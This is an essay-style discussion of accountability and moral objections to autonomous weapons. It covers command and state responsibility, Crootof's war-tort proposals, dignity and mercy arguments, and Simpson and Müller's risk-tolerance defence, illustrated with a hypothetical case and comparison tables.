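The doctrine of **command responsibility** makes superiors liable for a subordinate's crime if they had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. It does not make them liable for a robot's actions, because a machine cannot commit a crime. The doctrine still applies to crimes by people who work with the robot. If a technician deliberately deletes a hospital from the weapon's map and a colonel who learns of it does nothing, both may be guilty.

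Human Rights Watch (2015) concludes that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for autonomous weapons. It argues that punishment deters future crimes and assures victims that someone has been condemned for the harm they suffered. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove after a sensor misreading or a technical malfunction. The same difficulty arises when an ordinary guided bomb malfunctions, but autonomous weapons could make such cases more common. Lowering the standard to negligence would make convictions easier, but Crootof opposes this because it would weaken the moral authority of international criminal law.

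**State responsibility** does not require a guilty individual. A state must make full reparation for its forces' violations of IHL, for example through compensation or an apology. The claimant must still show a violation, and an attack that kills civilians through a reasonable mistake may not be one.

Crootof proposes borrowing from tort law, under which people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause even if they committed no crime. In the 2016 version, a "war tort" is a serious violation of IHL for which a state must pay. For autonomous weapons, she wants strict liability, meaning victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Under a negligence rule, a careful state would pay nothing for accidents, however often it used the weapon. Strict liability would make it pay for each one, which would give it a reason to use the weapon less. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) extends the idea to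 lawful acts that harm civilians.

The United States has paid victims of its military operations without admitting guilt. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault. It also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and the families of civilians killed in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof suggests that states may be more willing to pay than to accept moral blame. But the United States made these payments on its own terms, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a binding duty to pay.

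### A family in a van

Suppose an officer sends an autonomous munition to attack rocket launchers in a valley that its residents have left. The munition's rules allow it to strike only vehicles whose radar outline matches a launcher's. That night, a couple and their two children drive back to fetch medicine. Freezing rain coats the munition's radar with ice, which distorts the image in a way that no test had revealed and makes their van look like a launcher. The munition applies its rules correctly to the false image and kills all four. The manufacturer and the reviewers had tested the weapon thoroughly, and the officer had good reason to believe that no civilians were in the valley.

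| Theory | Who is liable or to blame | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's moral argument | The officer, as for a stray shell | If the munition had chosen its own goals, nobody could fairly be blamed |
| Acceptance in advance (Arkin; Champagne and Tonkens) | Whoever accepted responsibility for the mission | Nobody had accepted it |
| War crimes law | Nobody | The officer knew of the fault and accepted the risk |
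| Command responsibility | Nobody | A subordinate committed a crime and a superior ignored it |
| Existing state responsibility | Probably nobody | The force had neglected a feasible precaution |
| Ordinary civil claim | Perhaps the manufacturer, but legal immunities may block the claim | The design was negligent and the law allowed a suit |
| Crootof's 2016 proposal | The state, if the deaths count as a serious violation | Lawyers treat a reasonable mistake as no violation |
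| Crootof's 2022 proposal | The state | Nothing about fault, since the state pays for lawful harm too |
| Simpson and Müller | Nobody is to blame, though someone may owe compensation | The weapon fell short of the required reliability, or the officer used it outside its limits |

The 2022 proposal is the surest way to compensate the relatives because they would not have to prove a violation, but they would still need a court. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its compulsory jurisdiction. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent lawyers who could bring claims on behalf of victims.

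An officer's criminal liability could also change after the first accident. Once investigators find the problem with ice, an officer who knows about it and uses the munition in freezing rain may be acting recklessly. The responsibility gap is therefore widest for new faults, and it stays wide if a force doesn't investigate its mistakes or keeps the results from its officers.

### Whether a machine may kill a person at all

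The objection from dignity still applies if victims are compensated, and it also covers attacks on enemy soldiers who are lawful targets. In a 2012 article, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that every decision to take a human life deserves a person's attention because of its moral weight. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly argued to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. If it is inherently wrong to let machines decide, he wrote, no degree of technical competence could justify using them.

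According to the dignity objection, a machine should not kill people because it cannot grasp the value of a human life. An artillery shell cannot grasp it either, and a gunner who fires at map coordinates seldom knows who is there. Yet few people think that artillery violates its victims' dignity in a way that a rifle does not. Mines are a weaker counterexample, because many of the people who object to autonomous weapons also object to mines.

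A supporter of Asaro's view could answer that the gunner at least decided to shell that trench at that moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon leaves the time and victim to a sensor. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, argues that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect for them. In a response also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call this distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. The distinction is hard to maintain for a munition that strikes one watched trench two minutes after launch, but it is more plausible for a drone that searches a town for hours.

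Simpson and Müller instead reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and they expect people to get used to robots as they got used to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts. This prediction may be right, but it is a weak moral argument because people have also become used to practices that were wrong.

If dignity requires someone to consider each person before that person is killed, some killing by humans also violates it. An officer who approves a name on a computer's list after 20 seconds has barely considered the person. The objection does not apply to weapons that attack only missiles or empty vehicles. Where it does apply, people have to weigh it against the number of deaths. Someone who accepts Heyns's view would have to reject a weapon that killed only lawful targets, even if the soldiers it replaced would have killed several civilians.

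### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that follows a list will sometimes get the answer wrong. This is close to Hart's point about open texture, applied to morality instead of law.

The other objection would remain even if the machine always made the right decision. Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who obeys the laws of war but has no concern for the people he kills. Many would think it wrong to send him to fight, even if he shot only lawful targets. A machine cannot care about anyone either, so when it kills, it is only carrying out its program, not acting because a just cause requires it.

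*A case for “killer robots”* cites a reply by the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argues that such robots don't need sophisticated moral reasoning for almost all the harm they inflict to be permissible. People can do that reasoning and confine the robots to situations where simple rules are good enough. Such situations are easier to find at sea than in a town.

Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), argues that both Sparrow and Purves and colleagues rely on an incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. His criticism is convincing for a weapon with fixed rules. The program has no motives, so the reasons to examine are those of the people who wrote the rules and launched the weapon.

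The uncaring soldier is still disturbing, but this may be because his attitude suggests how he would act in other cases. A soldier who spares civilians because he cares about them will probably also spare people his orders don't cover. There is no similar reason to expect a weapon to spare people in situations its programmers did not foresee.

### Mercy beyond the law

Paul Scharre, the former Ranger who wrote *Army of None*, recalls that in 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountainside near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around them with some goats. She had a radio and was reporting their position to the Taliban, whose fighters arrived soon afterwards. When the team later discussed what they should have done, nobody suggested shooting her.

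Scharre believes that the law would have allowed killing the girl, because she was taking part in hostilities and the law sets no minimum age for a lawful target. Some lawyers would disagree, because under the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, force must not exceed what is necessary in the circumstances, and the team could perhaps have stopped her and taken her radio. But states and scholars dispute that part of the guidance, so a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target might well have killed her.

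Michael Walzer discusses less dramatic examples in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), under the heading "naked soldiers". During the First World War, the poet Robert Graves had a German in his rifle sights but did not want to shoot him because he was taking a bath. In Spain, George Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers. Both enemy soldiers were lawful targets who had done nothing to gain protection, but for a moment they looked like fellow human beings instead of enemies.

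A fixed rule could have protected the girl, such as one that forbids a weapon to fire at anyone who appears to be under 1.3 metres tall. If its sensors were accurate, the weapon would spare every small child. But an enemy who learned the rule could send more children to scout, which would put them at risk from other weapons.

A rule for the man with the trousers is much harder to write. "Do not shoot anyone who is bathing or half-dressed" would cover the examples above, but not a soldier who is reading a letter or helping a dog out of a ditch. A broader rule against attacking anyone who poses no immediate threat would protect all of them, but only if the machine could recognise threats.

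Human mercy is also unreliable. Graves would not shoot the man in the bath, but he handed his rifle to a sergeant who did. Mercy can protect people whom the writers of a rule did not think of, but only when a soldier willing to show it is there, whereas a rule protects everyone it covers. A force could keep some of the benefits of both by giving the weapon strict prohibitions and letting a person call off lawful attacks, though that person would have to see the target in time.

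### Whether lower risk is enough

Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons without claiming that machines can be merciful. They compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers build to withstand certain loads and floods. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths. They argue that regulators should likewise set a "tolerance level" for autonomous weapons, which is the reliability that morality requires of them.

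Let *r*₁ be the risk that a civilian will die unjustly if only human soldiers fight, and *r*₂ the risk if the force includes autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

- *r*₂ < *r*₁
- *r*₂ is as low as technology can feasibly make it

An example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman is meant to show why the distribution of risk matters as well as the number of deaths. In it, 20 million people face a danger and a government can choose between policies.

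| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but a million people could reasonably object to it because it exposes them to five times the risk they would face if the government did nothing. Under G, some people gain more than others, but everybody is safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble G, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and the enemy's civilians would face less risk than before.

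The argument is sound if *r*₂ is lower for every group of civilians. An average could hide a policy like F. If a weapon made townspeople safer but often mistook shepherds for fighters, the shepherds would have the same complaint as Lenman's million. Simpson and Müller accept that whether *r*₂ will be lower is a difficult question, and they offer no measurements. They expect the weapons to meet their conditions most easily in air-to-air combat, underwater and in nearly uninhabited areas.

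If a remotely operated weapon with the same veto would endanger fewer civilians, the condition that *r*₂ be as low as feasible also seems to require using that weapon wherever a radio link is practicable. That would leave autonomous weapons mainly for tasks in which a person would be too slow or out of contact.

Simpson and Müller want states to regulate these weapons instead of banning them, but they do not claim to have answered every objection. One objection they call serious is that governments may go to war more readily if their own soldiers are safe. A weapon that halved the civilian deaths in each war would not reduce the total if it also doubled the number of wars.
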